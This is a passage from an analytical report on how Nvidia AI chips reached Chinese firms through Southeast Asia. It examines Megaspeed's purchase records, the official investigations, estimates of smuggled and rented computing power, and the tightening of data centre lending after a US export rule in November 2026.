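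That total is much larger than the value of the hardware Megaspeed bought. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes it as contracts for Nvidia hardware, but the total includes building leases, refundable deposits, amendments to earlier deals and transfers between Megaspeed's own companies, and some entries overlap. Reuters could not establish which transactions went ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

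Megaspeed placed its largest hardware orders through its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. The supplier was Aivres Systems, a Californian company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on a US blacklist. The records don't give the number of chips, but the prices of the machines suggest what each one contained. The servers priced at about $244,000 plausibly held eight H100s or H200s each. The GB300 "modules" cost more than $3 million each, so they must be full racks of 72 processors.

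| Speedmatrix order | Value | Price per machine | Probable number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | $245,000 | 18,896 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | $244,000 | 8,704 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | $243,000 | 17,984 |
| 818 H200 servers | About $199 million | $243,000 | 6,544 |
| 249 GB300 racks | $804 million | $3.2 million | 17,928 |

These orders total about 70,000 chips and $2.4 billion, plus $136 million for extra GB300 components. The amount is similar to the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case, apparently by coincidence, since the supplier was different.

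### Who the machines were for

Two of the orders match agreements with Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers, and one Apex agreement, worth $445 million, covers exactly 2,248 computing modules. The records also list a $1.1 billion agreement among the Alibaba deals that adds 44,820 petaflops of computing power. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, and a GB300 processor performs about 2.5 petaflops at 16 bits, without the sparsity shortcut:

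249 racks × 72 processors × 2.5 petaflops = 44,820 petaflops

This exactly matches the capacity of the racks Speedmatrix ordered in July 2025. The two matches strongly suggest that Megaspeed was buying machines to fill particular Alibaba orders.

Alibaba also appears to have provided much of the money. Apex's deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems both come to about $3.45 million per machine, which falls between Speedmatrix's prices for a GB300 rack without the extra components ($3.2 million) and with them (about $3.8 million). InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting, says Apex had prepaid Megaspeed and other contractors about $4.2 billion for computing power in the region.

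The records support a case about who really bought the chips more than a case about smuggling. Renting the machines to Alibaba was lawful at the time, but prosecutors could argue that Megaspeed owned them in name only and that the supplier therefore needed a licence. They could argue this even if the chips never went to China. Alibaba could reply that large cloud customers often pay in advance and that the deposits were refundable.

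### Where Megaspeed planned to put them

Megaspeed's largest data centre agreement, from May 2025, was a seven-year, $897 million deal with the Malaysian company YTL DC South for 96 megawatts of capacity. A proposed $781 million deal with Computility Technology would have added 100 megawatts in Malaysia during 2026. The Straits Times also lists Malaysian agreements with Bridge Data Centres, GDS and Brightray Science, including leases worth $122 million, $66 million and $53 million.

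Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary also agreed to buy parts for 85 racks of GB200s at a data centre in Bangkok, and Megaspeed planned an Indonesian project with Apex that was to have 625 systems.

Electricity capacity gives a rough check on whether Megaspeed could have powered its hardware. An H100 or H200 server uses up to about 10 kilowatts and a GB300 rack about 135, so the machines in the table would need around 100 megawatts, excluding cooling. YTL and the smaller sites could have supplied most or all of that, and the Computility site would have added ample capacity. If Megaspeed had ordered far more machines than it could power, that would have been a sign of diversion. The plans show no such mismatch, but they don't prove that the machines arrived or stayed.

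### What the United States alleges about Megaspeed

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible export violations. According to the US Departments of Commerce and Justice, investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited the company that month and interviewed Alice Huang. The departments do not say whether the agents and officers found that any chips were missing. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

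It is unclear how well Nvidia's ban worked. Speedmatrix's $804 million order for GB300 racks is dated July 2025, a month after the ban, and the matching Alibaba agreement set a delivery deadline of 28 February 2026. Aivres may have cancelled the order, or Nvidia may have refused to supply the chips. If the racks arrived, a banned customer obtained some of Nvidia's newest hardware through a server maker.

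In November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies, including Alibaba-owned Apex, on the Entity List. The reason, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), was a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. BIS can list a company on that basis without finding that it has diverted anything, so the listing is still only official suspicion. So is the "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" given as the reason for naming five countries in the November 2026 rule, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

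The December indictment strengthened part of the case, because prosecutors now allege that chips were actually diverted on Megaspeed's behalf. They have still not charged Megaspeed or Alice Huang.

### What Singapore and Malaysia have found

Singapore's police and customs opened their own investigation in February 2025. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) describes the suspected offences as false declarations about server purchases and related conduct. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that the authorities found insufficient evidence of such offences by Alice Huang, partly because they had received limited information.

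Singapore warned her and barred her from returning. Police "found no offence", according to a summary in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). This finding does not clear the company. Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation, and Prime Minister Wong said on 24 November that the investigation would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

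Malaysia's trade ministry is checking with customs whether chips that entered the country have since left, and whether any exports were legal. Asked about Megaspeed moving Nvidia chips out of Malaysia, Prime Minister Anwar said there had "not been any indication of that", Teoh reports. His remark is weak evidence while those checks continue, particularly because Malaysia did not require an export permit for the chips before July 2025.

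### The replies and the inventory audit

Megaspeed says its business is "legitimate and lawful" and that it has systems to comply with US export controls. It did not immediately respond to questions about the December indictment. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and denies any diversion (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*).

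Nvidia responded to the report on Megaspeed's records by saying that its "policy is to comply" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in early December that he had seen no evidence of diversion. The new indictment became public less than two weeks later. Nvidia has since said that it is cooperating with the government, and it has delayed a quarterly filing while it examines possible export violations.

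The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, was helping Chinese companies evade export controls. Singapore police said they were also investigating the company. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

Megaspeed announced in November that an inventory audit would account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware. No results are public. A credible audit would start from the sales records of Nvidia, Aivres and Super Micro rather than from Megaspeed's own asset list. The alleged use of replicas in the Super Micro case is a reason to test the machines as well as count them.

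### Other official and press allegations

The allegation that the Bangkok company OBON helped to send servers to Alibaba, which Alibaba denies, belongs in the grade of official suspicion.

The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls. It drew on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, and its sources described Southeast Asia as one place where Chinese buyers obtained chips. The report is good evidence of a large black market, but it does not show how much of the $1 billion came through the region, since traders can also send chips to China from the United States, Taiwan or Hong Kong.

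### Estimates of the total

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the estimate, which became the usual figure in the debate. It draws on indirect evidence such as press reports about smuggling networks, so Grunewald and Fist had to judge how much trade the reporters had missed.

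*Diversion and Resale* (2026), a later estimate from the research group Epoch AI, gives a central figure of about 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled up to the end of 2025, with a range from roughly 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. This estimate covers a longer period than the earlier figure of 140,000 and measures computing power instead of counting chips, so the difference between the two does not mean that smuggling grew almost fivefold in a year.

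Neither estimate covers 2026. Researchers also cannot check them against seizures, as they sometimes do with drugs, because authorities have announced too few seizures of AI chips to show what share they catch. The police and press cases used in such estimates are not a random sample. A smuggler who deals in thousands of servers is more likely to attract attention than one who moves ten at a time, and reporters look hardest in places already under suspicion.

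### Why billing addresses and trade statistics mislead

US lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter in January 2025, AsiaOne reports. Early suspicion of the country relied heavily on how much of Nvidia's revenue was billed to Singapore. That figure cannot measure smuggling, because most of the goods billed there were shipped elsewhere.

Customs data record movements of goods, but they can count the same goods more than once. A $244,000 server that goes from Taiwan to Singapore and then to Malaysia may appear in both Singapore's and Malaysia's imports, adding $488,000 to the region's total. Transfers within a company can have the same effect. Megaspeed's records include a $44 million internal agreement for 200 H200 servers, and if those servers crossed a border, customs would have counted them again.

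Import values can also rise without any increase in the number of chips. One GB300 rack costs as much as 13 of the H100 servers that Speedmatrix ordered, so import values jump when a data centre moves to newer equipment. The values are also harder to interpret because tariff codes group AI servers with ordinary computers.

Analysts sometimes compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports. If Malaysia reported sending $500 million of servers to China and China reported receiving $800 million, the $300 million gap could indicate smuggling, but the two countries may also have valued the goods differently, counted them in different months or disagreed about where a shipment in transit came from. The method also misses smugglers who declare the servers as something else in both countries, because this leaves no gap in the figures for servers.

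Import records are more useful when investigators can connect them to a company and a building, as Bloomberg did to follow OBON's purchases. The records can show that a company imported more servers than its data centres could hold, but not where the extra machines went.

### How much can be tied to Southeast Asia

National totals for China do not show the route the chips took. The Super Micro case offers the best starting point for a regional figure, because prosecutors have put a value on it. At the prices Speedmatrix paid for H100 and H200 servers:

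$2.5 billion ÷ $244,000 × 8 = about 82,000 chips

$510 million ÷ $244,000 × 8 = about 17,000 chips

The first figure, about 12 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate, assumes that every server in the alleged scheme reached China. The second, about 2.5 percent, includes only the batch that prosecutors gave a specific value in March. Across Epoch AI's full range of estimates, the share could be anywhere from 1 to 28 percent. All these percentages are rough because many of the servers may have held newer chips, which cost more but provide more computing power.

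The other American cases add little to the total. The Florida charges cover 400 older chips, and the Texas plea does not establish a route through the region. The 917 servers in the Singapore case could add about 7,000 chips if all of the servers went on to China, which the charges do not allege. Megaspeed's 70,000 chips do not belong in the total without evidence that they left the data centres the company ordered them for.

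The true regional share could be far above 12 percent, since undetected smuggling does not appear in indictments. It could also be lower if the court finds that many of the Super Micro servers stayed in Southeast Asia.

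## How much Southeast Asian computing power Chinese companies rent

Even if none of the 70,000 chips that Megaspeed ordered ever left Malaysia, Alibaba could have used many of them remotely from China, so rental needs to be estimated separately from smuggling. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese AI companies get about 24 percent of their computing power from Nvidia chips rented abroad and about 22 percent from smuggled ones, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026).

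No government or cloud company publishes a total for rented chips, so researchers have to estimate it from known deals, the tenants of known buildings, and assumptions about the rest.

### Which rentals were lawful when companies agreed them

Most rentals agreed before 19 November 2026 were lawful. The Chinese business magazine Caijing lists three exceptions as of August 2026 in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*. A company could break US law if it was on the Entity List or a US sanctions list, if it hid its real owner behind a shell company or gave the provider false documents, or if it moved the chips to China.

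The first exception is more doubtful for the Entity List than for the sanctions list. US sanctions can forbid services as well as goods, but the Entity List restricts items subject to the EAR, and BIS had said that renting out computing power did not count as supplying such an item.

US officials have sometimes described rental as evasion. According to Caijing, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, said on 22 July that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had trained its Kimi K3 model on GB300 processors in Thailand to get around export controls. If Moonshot rented the processors under its own name from a genuinely independent owner, the rental broke no US export rule, whatever its purpose. The next month, BIS began a review to map how Chinese firms "legally rent" chips overseas, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*.

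Some companies tried to reserve more capacity just before the rule arrived. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays a Reuters story of 12 November that cited three unnamed people. They said Chinese firms had approached data centre operators and smaller AI labs were considering Southeast Asia. A contract signed that week could be lawful but hard to fulfil, because any chips shipped later for a large Chinese tenant would need a licence.

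### Four ways to get the computing power

| Arrangement | Who owns the servers? | What does the Chinese company control? | US position before 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leasing a hall | The Chinese company | The space and the machines | It needed a licence to obtain advanced AI chips |
| Renting whole servers | A cloud operator | The software on particular machines | The rental needed no licence |
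| Buying cloud time | A cloud operator | Its own programs, for as long as it pays | The rental needed no licence |
| Working through a non-Chinese chip owner | A company that buys chips to serve the tenant | Often the specification and all the capacity | Lawful if the owner was genuine |

Companies that use data centres in Southeast Asia normally lease a hall. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero finds in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that companies built only 16 percent of the region's data centres for their own use. The other 84 percent are colocation sites, where a landlord provides the building and power and customers bring their own machines. In the United States, self-built sites account for 48 percent of live capacity.

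A Chinese company could lease a data hall in Johor without a US licence, but it needed a licence to buy H100s to install there. Without one, it could install ordinary servers or arrange for another company to own the AI servers. A lease in a Chinese company's name is therefore weak evidence of how many advanced chips the company uses.

Renting whole servers suits a developer that needs the same machines for months. A customer renting cloud time can stop paying when the work ends, but may not get the same machines the next day. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data. Their company had rented about 300 Nvidia servers there.

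The chip owner can also be a large Western company. China Money Network's *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) reports that Tencent has agreed to lease 100,000 graphics processors in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle, and that ByteDance and Alibaba are seeking similar deals. Oracle needs a licence for a tenant of this size even though it is American.

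Nscale, a British cloud company, has about $3 billion of leases with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that Tencent will get 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia under one of these leases. Each GB300 has 60,000 TPP, so together they are 30 times the licence threshold. If Nscale agreed the deal before 19 November and the chips had not yet shipped, the contract was lawful, but the shipment now needs a licence both because Nscale is not American and because its tenant is Chinese.

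### ByteDance in Malaysia and Thailand

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has used several of these arrangements. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to deploy about 500 Nvidia systems in Malaysia with about 36,000 B200 processors, the type used in the GB200. Aolani would own the hardware, which would cost more than $2.5 billion, and ByteDance would use it.

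On those facts, ByteDance needed no US licence if Aolani really owned the processors and nobody had misled the supplier. The report described a plan, so it does not prove that all 36,000 processors arrived.

ByteDance also supports much of the region's data centre business as a tenant. Garcia Herrero finds that Bridge and DayOne, the two largest operators she classes as China-linked, hold 35 percent of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators. She also finds that their ties to China are mainly through ByteDance. Bridge's link is clearly commercial, since the American private equity firm Bain Capital bought out its former parent company in 2023.

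Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion towards a loan to ByteDance, reportedly for data centres in Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero puts their share at 64 percent, which implies a total of about $29.5 billion. The loan's size doesn't show how many AI chips it would buy, because the money may also pay for land, buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers.

In January 2025, Thailand's Board of Investment approved a TikTok data hosting project worth 126.8 billion baht, or about $3.8 billion. The size of the investment is a poor guide to how many H100s ByteDance can use in Thailand, because storing and delivering videos takes a lot of equipment that is not subject to export controls.

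### Megawatts, chips and computing power

Property researchers measure data centres in megawatts, the electrical power a site can supply. Chipmakers count processors, and AI researchers usually convert different processors into H100 equivalents. The figures for the Aolani project differ widely across these three measures.

A GB200 rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so 500 racks need about 60 megawatts before cooling. They hold 36,000 processors, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8 bits:

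36,000 × (5,000 ÷ 1,979) = about 91,000 H100 equivalents

The same 60 megawatts could have powered 48,000 H100s, at 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server. Newer chips can therefore provide nearly twice the computing power in a hall of the same size. A hall may also provide almost no computing power because the tenant uses it to store videos or has not yet moved in.

Capacity figures also differ in which buildings they count. Johor's contracted capacity rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to the research firm Structure Research, cited by Caijing. Contracted capacity includes space that customers have reserved in buildings that may not be finished, while live capacity covers only what is already operating. American companies have reserved some of Johor's contracted capacity.

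Even a count of installed chips overstates use, because tenants pay for reserved chips that sit idle while engineers repair a fault or prepare the next job. If ByteDance kept the Aolani processors busy 60 percent of the time, it would use the equivalent of about 55,000 H100s running constantly. Operators have the records to calculate actual use but no reason to publish them.

### How much data centre capacity is linked to China

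Garcia Herrero estimated in November 2026 that 32 percent of live data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, and that the share is above 45 percent in Malaysia and Thailand. She based the estimate on known owners and tenants, and warned that there is no public data on how much capacity serves Chinese firms.

Her upper bound is 63 percent, which assumes that every unknown tenant is Chinese. She gives the lower figure as a share of live capacity and the upper one as a share of total capacity. If both use the same base, the region divides roughly as follows:

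- 32 percent has a known Chinese link.
- 31 percent has unknown tenants (63 − 32).
- 37 percent has no known Chinese link.

Some of the unknown tenants are surely banks, local cloud companies or American firms that prefer not to advertise their locations, so assuming that all of them are Chinese would overstate the Chinese share. If Chinese links were as common among the unknown tenants as among the known ones, the regional share would be 32 ÷ 69, or about 46 percent. But nobody has shown that the two groups are alike, and Chinese companies worried about American scrutiny may have been more secretive than others.

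The share that Chinese companies rent could also be lower than 32 percent, because the estimate counts owners as well as tenants and may include a building that a China-linked operator rents to an American company. It also covers all data centres, not only those with AI chips. The estimate is a good guide to how exposed the region's landlords are to the new rule, but it doesn't reliably show how much AI computing power Chinese companies obtain there.

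### How much of China's computing power is rented

An October 2026 study by the Institute for Progress measured computing power directly by adding up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the *South China Morning Post*. Garcia Herrero puts the rented share at 23 percent in 2026 and up to 32 percent in 2027.

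| | 2026 | 2027 projection |
|---|---|---|
| Total available to China, in H100 equivalents | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |
| Rented abroad, in H100 equivalents | 1 million | 2.8 million |
| Rented share, calculated from these rounded figures | 22 percent | 32 percent |

The estimates of 22, 23 and 24 percent for 2026 differ partly because of rounding. These differences matter much less than the uncertainty in the estimate.

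The institute expected China to add 4.2 million H100 equivalents in 2027, including 1.8 million (43 percent) through rental. 정 notes that the projection assumes trends from before the November 2026 rule continue. It therefore shows roughly what Chinese companies would have rented without the rule and should not be used to forecast rentals under it. The institute also used the study to argue for tighter limits on cloud access, so it has an interest in the size of the estimate, but that is not a reason to dismiss the estimate.

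King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates the rented amount much less precisely, at between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. King starts from Epoch AI data showing that large American cloud providers hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold since 2022, then allows for what American AI labs rent. The top of the range is the most that could be available to Chinese customers. It is not a realistic estimate of what they rent, because it is almost twice the Institute for Progress's total for all of China's computing power. The institute's estimate of the rented amount, one million, is near the bottom of King's range.

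ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips from every source, including Western clouds, and found about 2.7 million H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's companion demand-side analysis estimated that China's AI companies would need 2.8 million for their work. The agreement is encouraging, but the second method involved a lot of guesswork, as its author admits. It also checks only the total, which could stay the same if Chinese companies rented more chips and smuggled fewer.

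Some published totals leave out rental. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counts chips by owner, so an H100 that Oracle owns in Malaysia would count toward the American total even if Tencent uses it. Epoch AI's figures for China also exclude smuggled chips. For both reasons, they understate the computing power Chinese developers can use.

### Does two-thirds of the rented power come from Southeast Asia?

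Garcia Herrero also writes that two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand "comes from Southeast Asia", meaning that the rented capacity is there. The claim directly follows the Institute for Progress estimate, but she credits it only to "data" and does not say whether the share is of megawatts, contracts or chips. If the share applies to the institute's figures, about 15 percent of all the computing power available to China in 2026 would be in Southeast Asia.

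The publicly reported deals offer a rough check. The table converts the chips in each deal into H100 equivalents. It assumes that Oracle would supply Tencent with B300s, the type China Money Network mentions, and includes only the two Megaspeed orders that match agreements with Alibaba.

| Reported arrangement | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle for Tencent, Southeast Asia | 100,000, type assumed | 253,000 |
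| Aolani for ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 91,000 |
| Megaspeed for Alibaba | 17,984 H200s and 17,928 GB300s | 63,000 |
| Nscale for Tencent, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | 15,000 |
| Total | | 422,000 |

Two-thirds of one million is about 670,000, and the four arrangements would cover over 60 percent of that. This makes the two-thirds claim plausible but does not confirm it. The Oracle deal alone supplies more than half of the total, and some of the chips may never have been installed. Reporters have also paid close attention to Southeast Asia and may have missed deals elsewhere. Garcia Herrero herself mentions deals in Japan and ByteDance data centres in Finland.

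### Training and serving models

There are no public figures on how many of the rented chips are used to train models and how many to run them for customers, but most of the evidence suggests that Chinese companies rent the newest chips mainly for training.

Several people in the data centre industry told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies had settled on training their models abroad and running them in China. This makes technical sense because companies can run a model on smaller groups of slower chips than they need to train it. China also has too few good chips of its own. Garcia Herrero estimates that two leading Chinese processors, from Huawei and Cambricon, perform about 55 to 75 percent below the H100.

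Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to train their top models on chips in Southeast Asia. Moonshot also seems to train its models on chips overseas. 정 reports that the company expects losing overseas computing power to stretch the time between its major models from six months to more than a year. If Moonshot used those chips mainly to answer customers' questions, it would be more likely to warn of slower or costlier service.

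Chinese companies also have good reasons to serve models from the region. Caixin's *Chinese Companies Need a New Cloud Playbook for AI Abroad* (2026) describes demand for foreign computing power from Chinese firms putting AI into devices and business software sold overseas. A chatbot for customers in Jakarta responds faster from Batam than from Beijing, and local hosting can help companies comply with data protection rules. ByteDance also needs computing power in the region to recommend videos to TikTok users, a use the November 2026 rule exempts.

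A developer may train a model on rented GB300s for three months and then serve it from the same servers, without changing the contract or telling the operator. A lease for 6,000 processors therefore shows how much computing power Tencent could use in Indonesia, but not how much of it Tencent would use to train its next model.

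## What has happened to data centre building since November 2026

Rental deals such as Tencent's for 6,000 processors in Indonesia depend on server deliveries and on bank loans to pay for them. Both have slowed since November 2026. Nvidia has reportedly told server makers to stop shipping to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and banks have held back loans for data centres with Chinese customers. By early December, no lender was publicly known to have cancelled a loan, and no developer to have abandoned a building.

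### The slowdown began before the rule

By January 2026, at least nine bankers in Asia at global lenders had already privately raised concerns about loans that would give Chinese users remote access to advanced American chips, according to Bloomberg's *Asia Bankers Fear US Scrutiny of Loans Involving Chips, China* (2026).

By July, Nvidia had also more than halved the number of Asian companies authorised to buy its AI chips after stricter checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*. Many of the companies that failed the checks were neoclouds, and they could reapply after making changes. Some operators therefore lost their chip supply months before they needed a US licence.

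Stock market investors were also losing enthusiasm for data centres, for reasons that had little to do with export controls. In October the Australian company Firmus shelved a share listing of about $5 billion. *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* (郑, 2026) puts the decision down to worries about Firmus's short operating record, heavy debts and enormous building plans. AirTrunk, owned by the American investment firm Blackstone, then postponed a listing of about $1.5 billion in Singapore.

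DayOne, the Singapore data centre company whose largest customer is ByteDance, paused its US listing on about 20 November. 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026) mentions the pause while discussing the new rule's effects, but the pause is weak evidence of those effects. DayOne had been considering a smaller or later share sale since October, and 信報財經新聞's *新加坡數據中心運營商DayOne傳暫緩美國IPO計劃* (2026) attributes the pause to investors' doubts about valuations.

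Bank lending held up better than share sales. On 13 October DayOne borrowed another 15 billion ringgit ($3.67 billion) from seven banks to expand in Malaysia, according to Reuters' *Singapore data centre developer DayOne secures $3.7 billion financing for Malaysia expansion* (2026). The banks made the loan five weeks before the rule, even though DayOne earned most of its revenue from ByteDance.

Financing had become much harder to get by 13 November, when banking executives told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres in Malaysia were on hold. BIS released the rule on 16 November and it took effect on 19 November, so the figure reflects a reaction to earlier news. Lenders expected new controls, and the Megaspeed affair was in the headlines. Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's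 former head (he has since returned to the job). Shares in YTL Power, whose group had agreed to house Megaspeed's machines, fell by an eighth that week.

The bankers' "half" is also a rough count of deals. Nobody has published a list of them, so their combined value is unknown.

### Four loans worth $7.8 billion

On 25 November Bloomberg reported that four loans totalling $7.8 billion were delayed, under extra review or short of lenders. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) identifies three of the borrowers. The fourth is probably a Thai data centre, because 中财网 reports that a private credit fund withdrew its support for a $300 million loan there, and adding that loan to the other three brings the total to $7.75 billion, close to Bloomberg's figure.

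| Borrower | Known Chinese customer | Loan | Reported position in late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, Malaysia | ByteDance | Up to $6.6 billion | Some lenders holding off for further checks |
| Aolani, Singapore-based cloud company | ByteDance | $480 million | Several banks reassessing; five had discussed leaving |
| Digital Halo, Malaysia | Alibaba | $372 million | One bank had decided not to take part |
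| Data centre in Thailand (probable fourth loan) | Not named | $300 million | One fund had withdrawn |

Bridge's loan makes up about 85 percent of the total. It is a larger version of an earlier request, and some of the money may refinance old debts rather than pay for new data halls. The other three loans are small for this industry. Aolani's, for example, would cover less than a fifth of the more than $2.5 billion that its planned hardware for ByteDance would cost.

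Banks have also found it harder to pass on the risk of existing loans. DBS, Singapore's largest bank, was arranging a risk transfer of about $1 billion, in which it would pay outside investors to bear part of the losses if borrowers default. 中财网 reports that the transaction has slowed.

It is too early to learn much about the rule's effect from regional financing totals. El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report in Spanish, puts loans to data centre companies in Asia-Pacific at more than $49 billion since 2023. Dealogic, a financial data company, counts $36.9 billion raised for data centres in the region between January and 2 December 2026, 45 percent more than in 2025. That implies about $25 billion for 2025, so Dealogic's total for two years is higher than Bloomberg's for four, and the two must count different kinds of borrowing. The Dealogic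 figure also covers 46 weeks before the rule and only two after it, so 2026 could be a record year even if lending froze at the end of November.

### Nvidia's halt to server shipments

The *Financial Times* reported on 26 November that Nvidia had instructed the companies that build its chips into servers to halt deliveries to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Dell and Super Micro then told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) reports that the halt covers servers built around Nvidia's most advanced AI chips. Nvidia declined to comment.

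The halt changes little for a Malaysian or Indonesian buyer, who needs a US licence anyway. It would restrict more than the law does if it also stopped servers already in transit on 19 November or exempt shipments to American cloud companies. It is unclear whether it does either.

Nvidia has reasons for caution beyond the licence requirement. According to Faisal, BIS presumes under the November 2026 rule that an exporter knows of a prohibited use if a foreign data centre will not or cannot disclose its ownership information. Sources told the *Financial Times* that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply. The length of the halt depends on that work, and no resumption was publicly known by early December.

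The cost of the halt is hard to estimate from the revenue of Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary, which was $104 billion in 2025. TechSpot notes that the subsidiary also books some of Nvidia's revenue from Taiwan and China, so only an unknown part of the total comes from servers for Southeast Asia.

Cloud companies with Chinese customers are also worried about the February deadline for licensing existing services. An executive at one provider told the *Financial Times* that there was "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply. Many of these companies have only imported chips, so they may never have dealt with BIS.

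### What lenders now ask for

Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase acted first, adding terms to the loan to Bridge that make the company responsible for following US export controls and the Entity List (Dina, 2026, *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*, citing a Bloomberg story of 18 November). If Bridge broke the rules, the banks could declare a default, which would normally let them demand early repayment. The wording was more specific than the usual sanctions clause, and the loan documents could still change.

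About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders told Bloomberg at the time that their firms had not changed their terms. They thought American banks faced more risk. But by 25 November, Singapore's major banks and Standard Chartered were reviewing their data centre clients, as was Citigroup.

In early December, lenders began questioning Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud that had signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September. The lenders include Citigroup, the Dutch bank ING, the French bank Natixis and Singapore's United Overseas Bank. They want to know whether Zankore can lawfully bring the chips into Indonesia and rent out their computing power, and what happens if BIS delays, refuses or withdraws a licence, according to *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Zankore has not drawn any of the money. Syndication, in which the first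 banks sell parts of the loan to others, has stalled.

Manoj Purush, who manages the Singapore office of the law firm Reed Smith, expects some lenders to require proof of a US licence before a borrower can draw money for chips. A borrower with a signed loan, a finished building and a customer could then be unable to order servers until BIS issued the licence. Two of Reuters' sources said lenders might cancel an undrawn loan if BIS never granted the licence.

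Purush points out that an operator could lose its main customer and still owe money for reserved electricity, construction and interest on other debts, in addition to the loan's cancellation fee.

He also expects data centres to ask customers who will use the computing power, and to require them to report changes in ownership or use. If banks insist on these clauses, a lender in Singapore may learn more about the tenants of a Johor data centre than the Malaysian government does, because Malaysia requires no such disclosure. The bank would have no duty to share this information with Malaysian officials, but the contracts would create records that investigators could later obtain.

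Borrowers who can answer lenders' questions can still get financing. AsiaOne reports that bankers and analysts see lenders becoming more cautious but not withdrawing from a profitable business. Nvidia has offered some customers financial guarantees, support for the resale value of their chips and commitments to rent computing power. These promises protect lenders if demand is weak, but they would not help much if the chips could not be delivered.

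### How the effects differ between operators

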